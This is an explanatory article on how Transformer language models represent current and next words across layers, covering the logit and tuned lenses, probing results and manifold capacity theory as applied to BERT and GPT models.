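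Another experiment shows that a side effect of training can look like an effect of the task. Voita and colleagues prevented the other tokens in a sentence from attending to one word at one layer, then measured how much those tokens' vectors changed. Rare words had an extreme influence at every layer of the left-to-right model and at the first layer of the translation encoder, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. They suspected that masked training, which hides or replaces some words, discourages heavy reliance on any single word. When they retrained the other two models with 10% of the input words replaced at random, the extreme influence disappeared.

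### Syntax to the left and to the right

The neighbour test also works for grammar. The CCG supertag of "chased" has one part for the noun phrase on its left and another for the noun phrase on its right. In "my dog chased a cat", a left-to-right model at "chased" has access to "my dog" but can only predict that an object will follow. Voita and colleagues therefore scored the left and right parts of the tag separately.

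In the left-to-right model, the share of neighbours with the same left part rose and then fell, while the right part became more important in the later layers. The early rise is good evidence that the model builds up syntactic information, because word identity was fading in the same layers. The automatic tagger used whole sentences to assign the tags, so the right part describes text that the model hasn't processed. The predictability of the following words therefore limits the right part's score.

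| What neighbouring vectors share | Left-to-right model | Masked model | Translation encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current word | falls steadily | falls, then recovers in the top two layers | falls slightly |
| Position in the sentence | fades | fades | largely remains |
| Adjacent words | previous word fades, next word forms | rises until layer 2, then falls | not a main result |
| CCG supertag | left part rises and falls, right part forms later | falls in the higher layers | not a main result |

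These curves suggest why Liu and colleagues found the middle layers of Transformers most useful for linguistic tasks. There, a vector already contains context and has not yet lost much of it as the prediction forms. Voita and colleagues also use the results to explain why masked models had been a better starting point than left-to-right models for other language tasks. The last layer of a left-to-right model represents the current and earlier words poorly, and it can't represent later words well because the model has no access to them.

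### Two labels for one vector

In a GPT-style model, the vector at "dog" in "my dog is hairy" belongs to two category manifolds. One is labelled by the current word and contains the vectors at every occurrence of "dog". The other is labelled by the next word, "is", so it also contains the vectors at "soup" in "the soup is cold" and at "it" in "it is late".

At layer 0, the occurrences of "dog" are identical except for their positions, while the vectors that precede "is" are scattered among thousands of words. At the last layer, the model scores each possible next word by a dot product with the vector, so hyperplanes divide the space into regions, one for each top prediction. Vectors grouped by the model's top prediction are therefore perfectly separable, but vectors grouped by the actual next word can be only as separable as the text is predictable. The occurrences of "dog" should at this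 layer be spread over the regions for "is", "barked", "and" and other words that can follow it.

In deeper layers of GPT, vectors should tend to be harder to separate by current word and easier to separate by next word. Any measure of separability therefore depends on which word is used to label the vectors. This includes manifold capacity, the number of groups per dimension that a linear classifier can still separate. A researcher who labels the vectors only by current word could conclude that deeper layers lose structure, when they are replacing grouping by current word with grouping by next word.

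The choice of label matters less for visible tokens in a masked model, where a token's own word and the predicted word are the same. Based on Voita and colleagues' results, separability should fall and then recover for these tokens. Their plots also show the expected rise in separability at masked positions. These positions formed their own cluster at the first layer and moved towards "is", "are", "was" or "were" in later layers.

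A vector with hundreds of coordinates has room for both words, so the expected fall doesn't have to happen. A fall also doesn't mean that the network erases the current word. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that GPT-style Transformers almost surely give different prompts different final vectors, given standard random starting weights and training. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

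They then recovered the exact input text from the vectors at a single layer. Their algorithm starts at the first position and runs candidate words through the model until one produces the observed vector, then moves to the next position. This requires the model's weights and the vectors at every position, so it is very different from a linear classifier. When the current word seems to be lost in a left-to-right model, it has become harder to read from the vector with a simple tool.

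### The logit lens

The models that Voita and colleagues trained were small even for 2019. To look for the same exchange of words in larger ones, researchers read a prediction from each intermediate layer. The simplest method is the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger introduced in 2020. It applies the model's final step to a vector h from an earlier layer:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) W

LayerNorm is a rescaling step, and W is the matrix that converts a final vector into one score per vocabulary word. Because each layer adds its output to its input, the final vector equals the intermediate vector h plus everything the remaining layers add. The logit lens sets those additions to zero. It works fairly well on GPT-2, where the decoded predictions gradually approach the model's final prediction.

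Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens works badly on several other models. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average prediction under the logit lens differed from the model's true average by about 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, whose sizes differ by a factor of 75, differed by 0.0068 bits.

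The logit lens sets the later layers' additions to zero, which is a poor approximation if those additions are far from zero on average. Different layers may also represent the same information along different directions, and the rogue dimensions that distorted cosine similarity can distort the lens as well. The lens can therefore give a nonsensical guess at layer 5 even if layer 5 contains a prediction.

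In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the logit lens's top guess was often the input word in more than half the layers. In those layers the lens mostly recovers the current word, so it would be a mistake to treat every guess as a prediction of the next word. The current and predicted words are easier to tell apart in models with separate input and output matrices. *InTraVisTo* (2025), which describes a visualisation tool, reports that the early layers of Llama and Mistral models make more sense when decoded with the input matrix, and the later layers with the output matrix.

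### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' alternative, the tuned lens, adds a correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

The matrix A can rotate and stretch the vectors of that layer, and b can supply the average of the missing additions. Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts A and b to minimise the divergence Σ p log(p/q), where p is the model's final probability for each word and q is the lens's. Apart from the rescaling step, the lens is a linear classifier of h, so its accuracy at each layer measures almost directly how separable the vectors are by predicted word.

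Like any trained probe, a tuned lens could find information that the model doesn't use. To test this, Belrose and colleagues removed one direction at a time from the vectors by setting it to its average value, then measured the effect on the lens and on the model's output. At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In another Pythia model, the two effects agreed less at earlier layers, so the lens is least reliable for claims about early predictions.

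*Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that, partway through the training of Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, while the model's own output on the same task was still at chance. The probe had found a direction that the output matrix did not yet use. That probe was trained on correct answers. A tuned lens is trained on the model's own predictions, so it is less likely to pick up information the model does not use, but it can still do some of the prediction itself. At layer 0, for example, a lens could learn that "United" often precedes "States" without using the model's layers.

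### When the next word forms

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At layer 1, the tuned lens's top token matched the model's final prediction at roughly 20 to 33% of positions. The match rate rose to about 56% in the middle layers and kept rising after that. The logit lens's top token matched at about 1% of positions in the early layers and 3 to 10% in the middle, and reached 30 to 50% only near the end.

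The tuned lens's rising accuracy supports the idea that vectors become more separable by predicted word, but it had to rise at some point because the model's final prediction is also the label. The gap between the two lenses is more informative. It indicates that for most of the network, the prediction lies along directions the output matrix doesn't read, and that the last layers move it into directions the matrix does read. In those layers, the additions to each vector grow to as much as ten times their earlier size.

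Lombardo and colleagues divide the process into three phases. They measured how much the directions that each lens corrects most strongly changed between neighbouring layers. On average, these directions settled over the first 20% of the depth, stayed stable for the next 59%, and shifted again over the last 21%. The team interprets these phases as proposing candidates, choosing among them, and outputting the chosen one. In deeper models, most of the extra layers belonged to the middle phase.

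The measurements support the boundaries better than the interpretation because they include no interventions on the models. The directions that need the most correction also don't necessarily contain the most information about the next word.

The early guesses are less impressive than the 20 to 33% figure suggests. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied tuned lenses to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of top guesses were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. With little context available, a common word is the guess most likely to be right. Later layers changed about 80% of the frequent-token guesses and nearly all of the rare-token guesses. Perhaps 15 to 20% of first-layer guesses therefore survived, which is not far below the bottom of Lombardo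 and colleagues' range.

A lens could favour common words because they appeared most often in its training data. To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained a lens with the updates for the most frequent token reduced by a factor of 1,000. The lens still produced that token very often in the early layers.

They also ran a test that doesn't use a lens. While Pythia-6.9B was answering a multiple-choice question, they replaced its vector at one layer with the vector from a sentiment task, whose answers are "positive" and "negative". The model still answered A, B, C or D when they did this in an early layer, but switched to "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. The switch occurred at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top, so on these tasks the lens tracks something the model uses.

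The depth at which a prediction forms also depends on the word being predicted. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives at closer to layer 20. Some of this difference arises because a lens that outputs "the" by default will appear to predict it early whenever the final prediction is "the". Factual answers are a better example because they aren't common words. For three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token emerged at around layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. Predicting "City" requires much less computation once "New York" is in the context.

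### What happens to the current word in larger models

The other half of the prediction, that the current word fades, holds overall, but the decline isn't steady. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to recover the input token from each layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and several models adapted for text search and comparison. Accuracy was high in the first layers, lowest around the middle of the network, and then partly recovered before falling again near the output. The current word is therefore harder to recover at the end than at the start, as in Voita and colleagues' left-to-right model.

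The share of nearest neighbours with the same word follows a different pattern, falling only in the late layers. In Qwen3-8B it ends between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied samples, according to *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*. Rizwan and colleagues' probe has a harder task, because it must pick the right token from the model's entire vocabulary. A word's vectors could stay close together while its input embedding became harder to recover from them with a linear map.

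There is less evidence from larger masked models. In *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, Wang, Ding and Zou (2025) measured how well a linear decoder could recover a text's tokens from its embedding. Recovery declined gradually across the layers of RoBERTa-large, a masked model, while in the autoregressive OPT-2.7B it rose and then fell in the late layers. The decline in RoBERTa-large doesn't match the late recovery that Voita and colleagues found, but it is only weak evidence against that finding because the measure concerns whole sentences more than single tokens.

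*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compares the fading of the word with what happens to its grammatical form. It reports the accuracy of linear probes for a word's lexeme, which is its dictionary entry ("walk" for "walked"), and for its inflection, such as past tense or plural. These are the results on German text for two autoregressive models, at five depths from input to output:

| Model and label | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
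|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish German, lexeme | 0.886 | 0.831 | 0.707 | 0.627 | 0.569 |
| Goldfish German, inflection | 0.911 | 0.946 | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, lexeme | 0.480 | 0.942 | 0.811 | 0.764 | 0.651 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, inflection | 0.744 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.950 | 0.935 |

Qwen's low score for lexemes at the input probably reflects its tokenizer. A vocabulary that isn't designed for German splits many German words into fragments, and one fragment often doesn't identify the word until attention has combined it with the others. The score for Goldfish German, which was trained only on German, starts high and falls throughout.

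In both models, the lexeme becomes much harder to recover after the first quarter of the network, while inflection stays about as easy to recover. The inflection probe has an easier task because there are far fewer inflections than lexemes, but that doesn't explain why only the lexeme curve falls. A GPT-style model can apparently make the current word harder to recover while keeping its grammatical category separable.

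## How manifold capacity measures the separation of word classes

Probes showed that inflection stays separable while the lexeme becomes less so, but their scores are hard to compare when one label has a few values and another has thousands. Mamou and colleagues instead used manifold capacity, which extends an older result about single points to groups of vectors.

### Separating single points

A perceptron is a linear classifier that labels each point plus or minus. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many labellings of P points in N dimensions a perceptron can reproduce. If the separating plane passes through the origin and the points have no accidental alignments, the number is

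C(P, N) = 2 Σₖ (P − 1 choose k), with k running from 0 to N − 1

Four points in two dimensions have 16 possible labellings, of which 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 are separable. Exactly half of all labellings are separable whenever the number of points, P, is twice the number of dimensions, N.

The share of labellings of P points in N dimensions that a plane can separate equals the chance that P − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than N heads, so when N is large, the share drops abruptly as P passes 2N. In BERT's 768 dimensions, a plane can separate more than 99.9% of the labellings of 1,400 points, half of those of 1,536 points, and fewer than one in 10,000 of those of 1,700. The critical ratio, P/N = 2, is the capacity of the perceptron.

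Elizabeth Gardner extended this result in 1988 to planes that must keep a minimum distance, or margin, from every point. In the form that Chung and colleagues use, the capacity α₀ at margin κ is

1/α₀(κ) = ∫ (κ − t)² φ(t) dt, for t from −∞ to κ
= (1 + κ²) Φ(κ) + κ φ(κ)

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(κ) is the area under it to the left of κ. A margin of 1 is the typical distance between a random point and a random plane. Capacity is 2 with no margin, 0.52 at a margin of 1 and 0.20 at a margin of 2.

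### From points to groups

Manifold capacity replaces each point with a group of vectors that must all get the same label. If the groups are parts of speech, a random labelling might put nouns, determiners and adverbs on the plus side and verbs and prepositions on the minus side. The capacity is the number of groups per dimension, P/N, at which about half of these random labellings are separable.

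If every group shrinks to a single point, the capacity is 2. At the opposite extreme, the groups have no structure. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) describes this case by assigning random points to groups of M at random. A labelling by group is then no easier to separate than any other labelling of all M × P points. Half the labellings are separable when M × P = 2N, so the capacity, P/N, is 2/M. For groups of 50 vectors, that is 0.04.

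The value 2/M is a baseline that capacity can fall below, although researchers call it the lower bound. For example, if each group has two vectors (M = 2) at opposite ends of a very long line, the baseline is 1 but the capacity is 2/3. The capacity is lower because a plane has to run almost parallel to every line to keep both ends of each line on the same side.

### Finding the capacity by search

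A computer can measure capacity directly. It randomly projects all the vectors onto a smaller number of dimensions, n, gives each group one of two labels at random, and checks whether a plane separates the groups with different labels. It repeats this with many labellings, then lowers n if most were separable and raises it if most were not. The capacity is the number of groups, P, divided by the n at which about half the labellings are separable.

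Mamou and colleagues took 20 vectors per group and tried 51 labellings at each n. They stopped when the separable share was within 0.05 of one half, or after 100 steps. A search with 80 words might go like this:

| Dimensions tried | Separable labellings | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 51 of 51 | halve n |
| 192 | 49 of 51 | halve n |
| 96 | 0 of 51 | try halfway between 96 and 192 |
| 144 | 26 of 51 | stop |

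The capacity is 80/144, or 0.56. With only 51 labellings, the share has a standard error of about 0.07, but this hardly affects the capacity estimate because the share changes steeply with n.

The search fails when the groups are badly tangled. Eighty unstructured groups of 50 vectors would need 2,000 dimensions for half their labellings to be separable, but BERT has only 768. A theory that predicts capacity from the shapes of the groups avoids this problem.

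### Which vectors determine the plane

When several planes separate the groups, the theory uses the one with the widest margin. Each group contributes at most one anchor point to this plane, and groups far from the plane contribute none. An anchor point is either one of the group's vectors or a weighted average of several. Replacing every group with its anchor point would give the same plane.

A group's anchor point depends on the other groups and their labels. The anchor point for nouns, for example, might lie near "trading" when nouns are being separated from verbs, and near "Monday" when they are being separated from adverbs. The theory therefore uses the statistics of anchor points over many random situations.

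Chung and colleagues calculate these statistics with a mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces the separate influences of many particles on one particle with a single combined influence. They represent the combined effect of all the other groups on the plane by a random vector T. This vector determines where one group would lie relative to the plane if that group had no say in it. They then find the smallest correction that brings the whole group onto the correct side, and call its squared length F. The capacity is

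α = 1 / (average of F)

For a group with a single point, T is one number drawn from the bell curve. Half the time it is positive, so the point is already on the correct side and F is 0. Otherwise the correction has length |T|, and F is T². The average of T² is 1, so the average of F is 1/2 and the capacity is 2, as Cover found.

The formula works because the plane's weights have a fixed total squared length, N. Each group uses F of it on average, so there is room for N/F groups. The number of dimensions cancels out of P/N, so the theory can give a capacity even where the search can't.

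When groups differ in shape, the theory averages the inverses of their capacities. If half the groups have a capacity of 1 and the other half 0.1, the average inverse is 5.5 and the overall capacity is 1/5.5, or about 0.18. A few word classes that are hard to separate can therefore keep a whole layer's capacity low.

The theory is exact only for infinitely many groups and dimensions, but its predictions agreed well with the results of direct searches in Cohen and colleagues' image networks and in Mamou and colleagues' test of BERT.

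### Radius, dimension and centre correlation

Manifold radius, R, is the typical distance from a group's centre to its anchor points, divided by the centre's distance from the origin. A smaller radius raises capacity because the plane can pass closer to the centre without cutting through the group.

Manifold dimension, D, is the effective number of directions in which the anchor points spread:

D = average of (t · ŝ)²

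Here t is the part of the random vector T that lies along the group's own directions of variation, and ŝ is a vector of length 1 pointing from the centre to the anchor point. In a ball, the anchor point always lies opposite t, so the average equals the ball's ordinary number of dimensions. A lower dimension raises capacity because the group can extend towards the plane in fewer directions.

Long directions contribute more to manifold dimension than short ones. Chung and colleagues calculated the manifold dimension of a 200-dimensional ellipsoid with 10 long axes and 190 that were a tenth as long. It was about 14 when the ellipsoid was small and approached 200 as they enlarged it. Manifold dimension thus depends on size, unlike intrinsic dimension. A ring has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but if it winds through 20 dimensions, its manifold dimension can approach 20.

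Centre correlation is the average absolute cosine similarity between the centres of different groups. If the centres of singular and plural nouns are close together, half of all random labellings still put them on opposite sides, and the separating plane then has to fit into the narrow gap between them. Lower centre correlation usually means wider gaps.

### A worked example

For groups with a manifold dimension of about 5 or more, Chung and colleagues found that capacity depends almost entirely on R and D:

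α ≈ α₀( R√D / √(1 + R²) )

R√D is roughly how far a group extends from its centre towards the plane. Separating the groups is therefore about as hard as separating their centres with a margin of that size. Dividing by √(1 + R²) adjusts for the greater length of vectors that lie away from the centre.

With R = 1 and D = 8, the effective margin is √8/√2, or 2. Gardner's formula gives a capacity of 0.20 at that margin, enough for about 154 groups in 768 dimensions. Changing the radius and dimension gives these values:

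| Radius | Dimension | Effective margin | Capacity | Groups in 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2.83 | 0.11 | 85 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 154 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 1.79 | 0.24 | 183 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 1.26 | 0.39 | 300 |

Halving either the radius or the dimension roughly doubles capacity here. For very large groups, capacity depends mainly on the dimension. At a dimension of 16, reducing the radius from 6 to 3 raises capacity only from 0.060 to 0.065.

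The formula also comes close to the baseline for unstructured groups. Cohen and colleagues showed that random groups of M points have a radius of √(π − 1), or 1.46, and a dimension of about 0.73M. For M = 50, the dimension is 37 and the effective margin is 5, so the formula gives a capacity of 0.038, compared with the exact value of 0.04.

They used these measures to study AlexNet, an image classifier. From the pixels to the last layer before the output, the radius of its object groups fell from above 1.4 to 0.8 and their dimension fell from above 80 to about 20. By the formula, these changes would raise capacity from roughly 0.02 to 0.11. The fall in dimension accounted for most of the improvement, and an untrained copy of the network improved very little. *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition* (2020) reports a similar separation of words in speech recognition networks. In one of these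 networks, phonemes and parts of speech also became more separable.

### What capacity leaves out

Capacity differs from probe accuracy because it depends on arbitrary splits of the categories into two roughly equal halves. A probe for nouns has to separate one category from all the others, which is often easier. Chung and colleagues note that, for single points, capacity grows roughly as 1/(f |log f|) when only a small fraction f of the labels are positive, although large groups benefit less. Capacity and probe accuracy could therefore move in different directions across the same layers.

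Capacity also ignores the order of labels. Suppose a layer arranged 22 dependency depths in order along a line. A linear readout could recover the depth of every word, but a plane can cut the line at just one point, so planes could produce only 44 of the 4.2 million ways to split the depths into two classes. Mamou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a measure based on regression instead.

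*Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (Slatton, Chou and Chung, 2026) defines regression capacity as the largest number of groups per dimension at which a single set of weights can give every vector in each group its correct number, within a chosen tolerance. For uncorrelated single points and zero tolerance, it is 1, half the perceptron's capacity, because matching an exact number is harder than falling on the correct side of a plane. Regression capacity for an object's size and position was higher in monkey recordings from an intermediate visual area than in the raw pixels, and higher still in a later area. Regression capacity would suit dependency depth better than ordinary capacity does.

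Capacity also depends on the number of vectors per group. The baseline is 0.1 for groups of 20 and 0.04 for groups of 50, so raw capacities from samples of different sizes aren't comparable. Mamou and colleagues had 50 examples of each dependency depth except the four greatest, which had 12, 12, 5 and 4. This lowered the average group size to about 42 and raised the baseline to 0.047. Fifty vectors also can't cover a class such as nouns, which contains thousands of words. Capacity depends slightly on the number of groups too. In Cohen and colleagues' networks, it levelled off at about 50 groups, more than the 33 parts of speech in the BERT test.

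Classes with a low capacity may still be separable by a curved boundary, and *Nonlinear classification of neural manifolds with contextual information* (2024) extends the theory to nonlinear classifiers. Even when capacity is high, the model may not use the separation. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, a language model classified sentences after being given five examples. Its accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on the examples, while the capacity of its final vectors hardly changed. The categories were separable in every case, but the output matrix often didn't map the vectors to the correct labels.

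Capacity also doesn't show how well a classifier would do on new vectors, as Chung and colleagues pointed out. Reducing the number of dimensions until random labellings start to fail prevents the trivial success that a few points in hundreds of dimensions would give, but it doesn't replace a test on unseen words. *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026) describes a newer theory from Chung's group that predicts performance in new situations from four geometric properties, including how separate the directions that carry useful information are from those that carry noise. The theory predicted performance in artificial networks, rats and monkeys.

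### Groups that resemble each other

The original theory assumes that the positions and orientations of the groups are unrelated, which is unlikely to hold for language. Past-tense verbs should be closer to present-tense verbs than to determiners, and context may change many words' vectors in similar ways.

Cohen and colleagues dealt with similar centres by removing the few directions that the centres share before applying the theory. In *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability*, Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung (2022) found that this correction substantially overestimated capacity in the later layers of a ResNet-50 image network. They derived a formula that includes the correlations directly, and it matched the simulations.

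For spherical groups without a required margin, the new formula depends on the number of dimensions of the spheres and on one ratio:

r√(1 − λ) / (r₀√(1 − ψ))

Here r is the radius of the spheres, r₀ is the distance of their centres from the origin, ψ is the correlation between centres and λ is the correlation between the directions in which the groups spread. A smaller ratio means a higher capacity. Raising ψ from 0 to 0.75 lowers capacity as much as doubling the radius would, while raising λ from 0 to 0.75 increases capacity as much as halving the radius would. For example, if longer sentences shifted every word's vector in the same direction, the shift would not move any vector across a plane parallel to that direction.

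The formula also implies that capacity is much less sensitive than cosine similarity to the rogue dimensions in GPT-2 and BERT. Adding the same large coordinate to every vector pushes the centre correlation towards 1, but it also moves the centres further from the origin. These two changes cancel exactly in r₀√(1 − ψ), so the capacity stays the same. A high centre correlation on its own is therefore weak evidence that word classes are tangled.

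Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*, turned the theory into a method for analysing real recordings and applied it to more than seven neuroscience datasets. The BERT test predates both this method and Wakhloo and colleagues' formula, but its predicted capacities closely matched the simulated ones in the layers above the input, so correlations between word classes probably did not distort its capacities much. The separate values for radius and dimension are less certain. *The Geometry of Prompting* warns that when groups are correlated, radius and dimension may no longer correspond to size and number of directions in the ordinary sense.

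## The 2020 test of predictive and contextualised manifolds

*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, by Mamou and colleagues, reports the first measurements of manifold capacity in Transformer language models. With depth, words and grammatical categories became easier to separate at masked positions, but at visible tokens words became much harder to separate and most grammatical categories somewhat harder.

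### Five models and five kinds of label

Mamou and colleagues tested five pretrained models whose vectors all have 768 numbers. BERT and the first GPT have twelve layers each. RoBERTa has BERT's architecture, but its developers trained it on larger batches of text and dropped the task of judging whether one passage follows another. ALBERT uses the same weights in all twelve layers. DistilBERT has six layers and was trained to imitate BERT.

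The word labels were the 80 most frequent words in the Penn Treebank, a hand-labelled corpus. Most are function words such as "the" and "of", but the list also includes "shares", "billion" and "trading", because the corpus contains a lot of financial news. The 33 parts of speech are finer than those of school grammar, with separate tags for singular and plural nouns and for several verb forms. There were also 61 semantic tags and 22 dependency depths, from 0 to 21. The 37 named-entity tags were made up of two for each of 18 types of entity, one for the beginning of a name and one for its continuation, and one for words outside any name.

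For each label, the team drew 50 occurrences at random, calculated the capacity and geometry of the groups at every layer, and averaged the results over five repetitions.

The researchers collected the vectors in two ways. Suppose the sentence is "the company has new shares" and the target word is "company". For a predictive manifold, they replaced "company" with the mask token and took the vector at that position. They gave this vector the missing word's labels, so it belonged to the groups for "company" and for singular nouns. For a contextualised manifold, they left the sentence intact and took the vector at "company" itself. If a tokenizer split a word into fragments, they averaged the fragments' vectors.

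### Opposite trends at masked and visible positions

At masked positions in BERT, capacity rose with depth for words, parts of speech, semantic tags and named entities, by similar amounts relative to the first layer. The groups' radii also shrank, the groups spread in fewer directions, and their centres became less correlated. The theory links all three changes to higher capacity.

Parts of speech showed the same trend in RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT. The rise therefore doesn't depend on next-sentence prediction, which RoBERTa wasn't trained on. It doesn't require layers with different weights either, because ALBERT applies the same layer repeatedly.

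Capacity describes only the vectors in the sample, so Mamou and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to separate each part of speech from all the others. They trained on 80% of the masked vectors and tested on the rest, then repeated this with only 10% for training. In both cases, the share of a class's vectors that fell on the correct side of the classifier's plane rose with depth. The vectors also tended to lie further from the plane, relative to the distance between the centre of the class and the centre of the other vectors.

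At visible tokens, words were easiest to separate at the input, where each has its own stored vector. Their capacity then fell steeply in all five models, while radius, dimension and centre correlation rose. Capacity fell by about 0.6 for words and about 0.06 for semantic tags. One sentence in the supplement swaps the masked and visible trends for words, but the rest of that paragraph agrees with the main text.

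| Label | Groups | Capacity at masked positions | Capacity at visible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 80 | rises | falls steeply |
| Part of speech | 33 | rises | falls less |
| Semantic tag | 61 | rises | falls less |
| Named entity | 37 | rises | changes little |
| Dependency depth | 22 | falls | changes little |

Mamou and colleagues attribute the observed trend to two opposing effects of context. Context blurs the identity of each word, which makes categories harder to separate because a word largely determines its category. For example, a tagger that gives every word its most frequent semantic tag is right about 77% of the time. But context also adds information about the category, which partly offsets this loss. For named entities, the two effects roughly cancel. The radius of their manifolds shrank, while the dimension and centre correlation grew.

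In the published abstract, Mamou and colleagues report that linguistic manifolds emerge with depth, but they don't mention that this result depends on masking. For visible tokens, the manifolds emerge only in special cases, such as for words that can be more than one part of speech.

Dependency depth was the exception at masked positions. In later layers, its groups had smaller radii and less correlated centres, but they spread in more directions and their capacity fell. This is probably because capacity does not depend on the order of the labels.

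Position could also have contributed to the fall. A word 20 steps from the root can only occur in a long sentence, and probably tends to come late in it. A masked vector starts with information about its position, so the first layers could separate very deep words from shallow ones without using any grammatical information. Voita and colleagues found that information about position fades across the layers of masked models, so this advantage would fade too.

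### Shuffled labels and untrained networks

Mamou and colleagues compared BERT's capacities with two controls. In the first, they shuffled the vectors among the groups but kept the group sizes the same. Capacity then stayed close to the baseline for unstructured groups, which is 2/M for groups of M vectors, or 0.04 when M is 50. Real categories therefore have structure that random groups of the same vectors lack.

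The second control was a copy of BERT with random weights. At masked positions, its capacity fell with depth instead of rising, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the trend. At visible tokens, its capacity started above the baseline, because even random input vectors differ from word to word, which is enough to make some categories partly separable. It then barely changed from layer to layer.

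The masked result therefore passes two of the tests set out at the start, because the rise is larger than in an untrained network and extends to vectors outside the training set. But neither control separates grammar from word identity. Shuffling individual vectors scatters the occurrences of "company" over all the groups, which destroys both kinds of structure. A stricter control would keep the occurrences of each word together and assign whole words to random classes. If real parts of speech had a higher capacity than these random classes, the difference would be due to grammar.

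### What the normalised curves hide

The main figures divide each capacity by its value in the first layer, which makes trends easy to compare but hides how separable the categories are. An increase of 0.04 doubles a curve that starts at 0.04 but raises one that starts at 0.15 by only about a quarter. Masked vectors contain almost no information about the word at first, so their capacity probably starts near the baseline, where small gains look large. Mamou and colleagues report that visible tokens had the higher capacity overall, even though their curves fall.

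Two tables in the supplement provide enough data to calculate absolute capacities for parts of speech at visible tokens. The tables come from an experiment in which the team trained BERT further, but their first entries, taken after a single update, should be almost the same as for the original model. The capacity, presumably at the last layer, was 0.0903, or 0.6111 times the value at the input embedding. The input value was therefore about 0.148.

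Dividing the 33 parts of speech by each capacity gives the number of dimensions at which half of all random splits are separable:

| Vectors | Capacity | Dimensions needed for 33 parts of speech |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, input embedding | 0.148 | 223 |
| BERT, after the fall | 0.090 | 365 |
| Unstructured groups of 50 | 0.040 | 825 |

After the fall, the parts of speech in these samples are less separable in BERT's deeper layers, but still easy to separate. Separating them takes more dimensions than before, but less than half of BERT's 768. Unstructured groups would need more than 768.

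### How much of the masked rise follows from training

At masked positions, manifold capacity for words was almost certain to rise across the layers, because the vectors start with almost no information about the missing word and BERT has to predict it from the last layer. The rise therefore mainly confirms that manifold capacity measures what it should.

Capacity increased over the course of the layers, as its ratio to the first layer's capacity shows. The training task doesn't determine how this rise is distributed. BERT could have gathered context for eleven layers and separated the words only in the twelfth.

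Parts of speech are more informative because BERT is trained without part-of-speech labels. But a word largely determines its tag, so the rise for tags could be a side effect of the rise for words, depending on how the words are arranged.

Suppose BERT's final vectors identified each missing word perfectly but placed the words at random. A sample of 50 singular nouns would consist mostly of different words, scattered among the adjectives and verbs, so the nouns' capacity would be close to 0.04, the same as for shuffled labels. Only parts of speech with very few words would have a higher capacity. Three of the 33 tags cover a single word each: "to", "whose", and "there" as in "there is a problem". The theory averages inverse capacities, so if these three tags became perfectly separable and the rest stayed at the baseline, total capacity would rise only from 0.040 to 0.044. Even if half of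 the tags became perfectly separable, total capacity wouldn't quite double.

Word identity alone would therefore raise capacity far more for words than for parts of speech, but Mamou and colleagues found similar relative rises for both. This suggests the vectors for different missing nouns also move towards each other, or at least away from those for verbs. Training can explain this too, because a context rarely allows just one word, and the words it allows tend to share a part of speech. In "the company has new MASK", the missing word could be "shares", "owners" or "problems", but is very unlikely to be "because". Vectors that must give high probabilities to similar sets of words will end up close together.

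### Evidence that BERT uses the category

Other experiments support the idea that BERT often identifies a missing word's category without identifying the word. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) measured both at masked positions. BERT's top guess was the missing word 57.0% of the time. A linear probe on the final vectors identified the word's part of speech, out of twelve, 84.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common one.

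Even if the probe was right every time BERT guessed the word correctly, the remaining 27 percentage points must come from the 43% of positions where BERT guessed wrong, so the probe was correct at no less than about 64% of those positions. They also found that a probe could read the part of speech accurately at masked positions only towards the last layers, but scored above 80% at visible tokens in every layer. This independently confirms the rise at masked positions, using a different measure and a different version of BERT.

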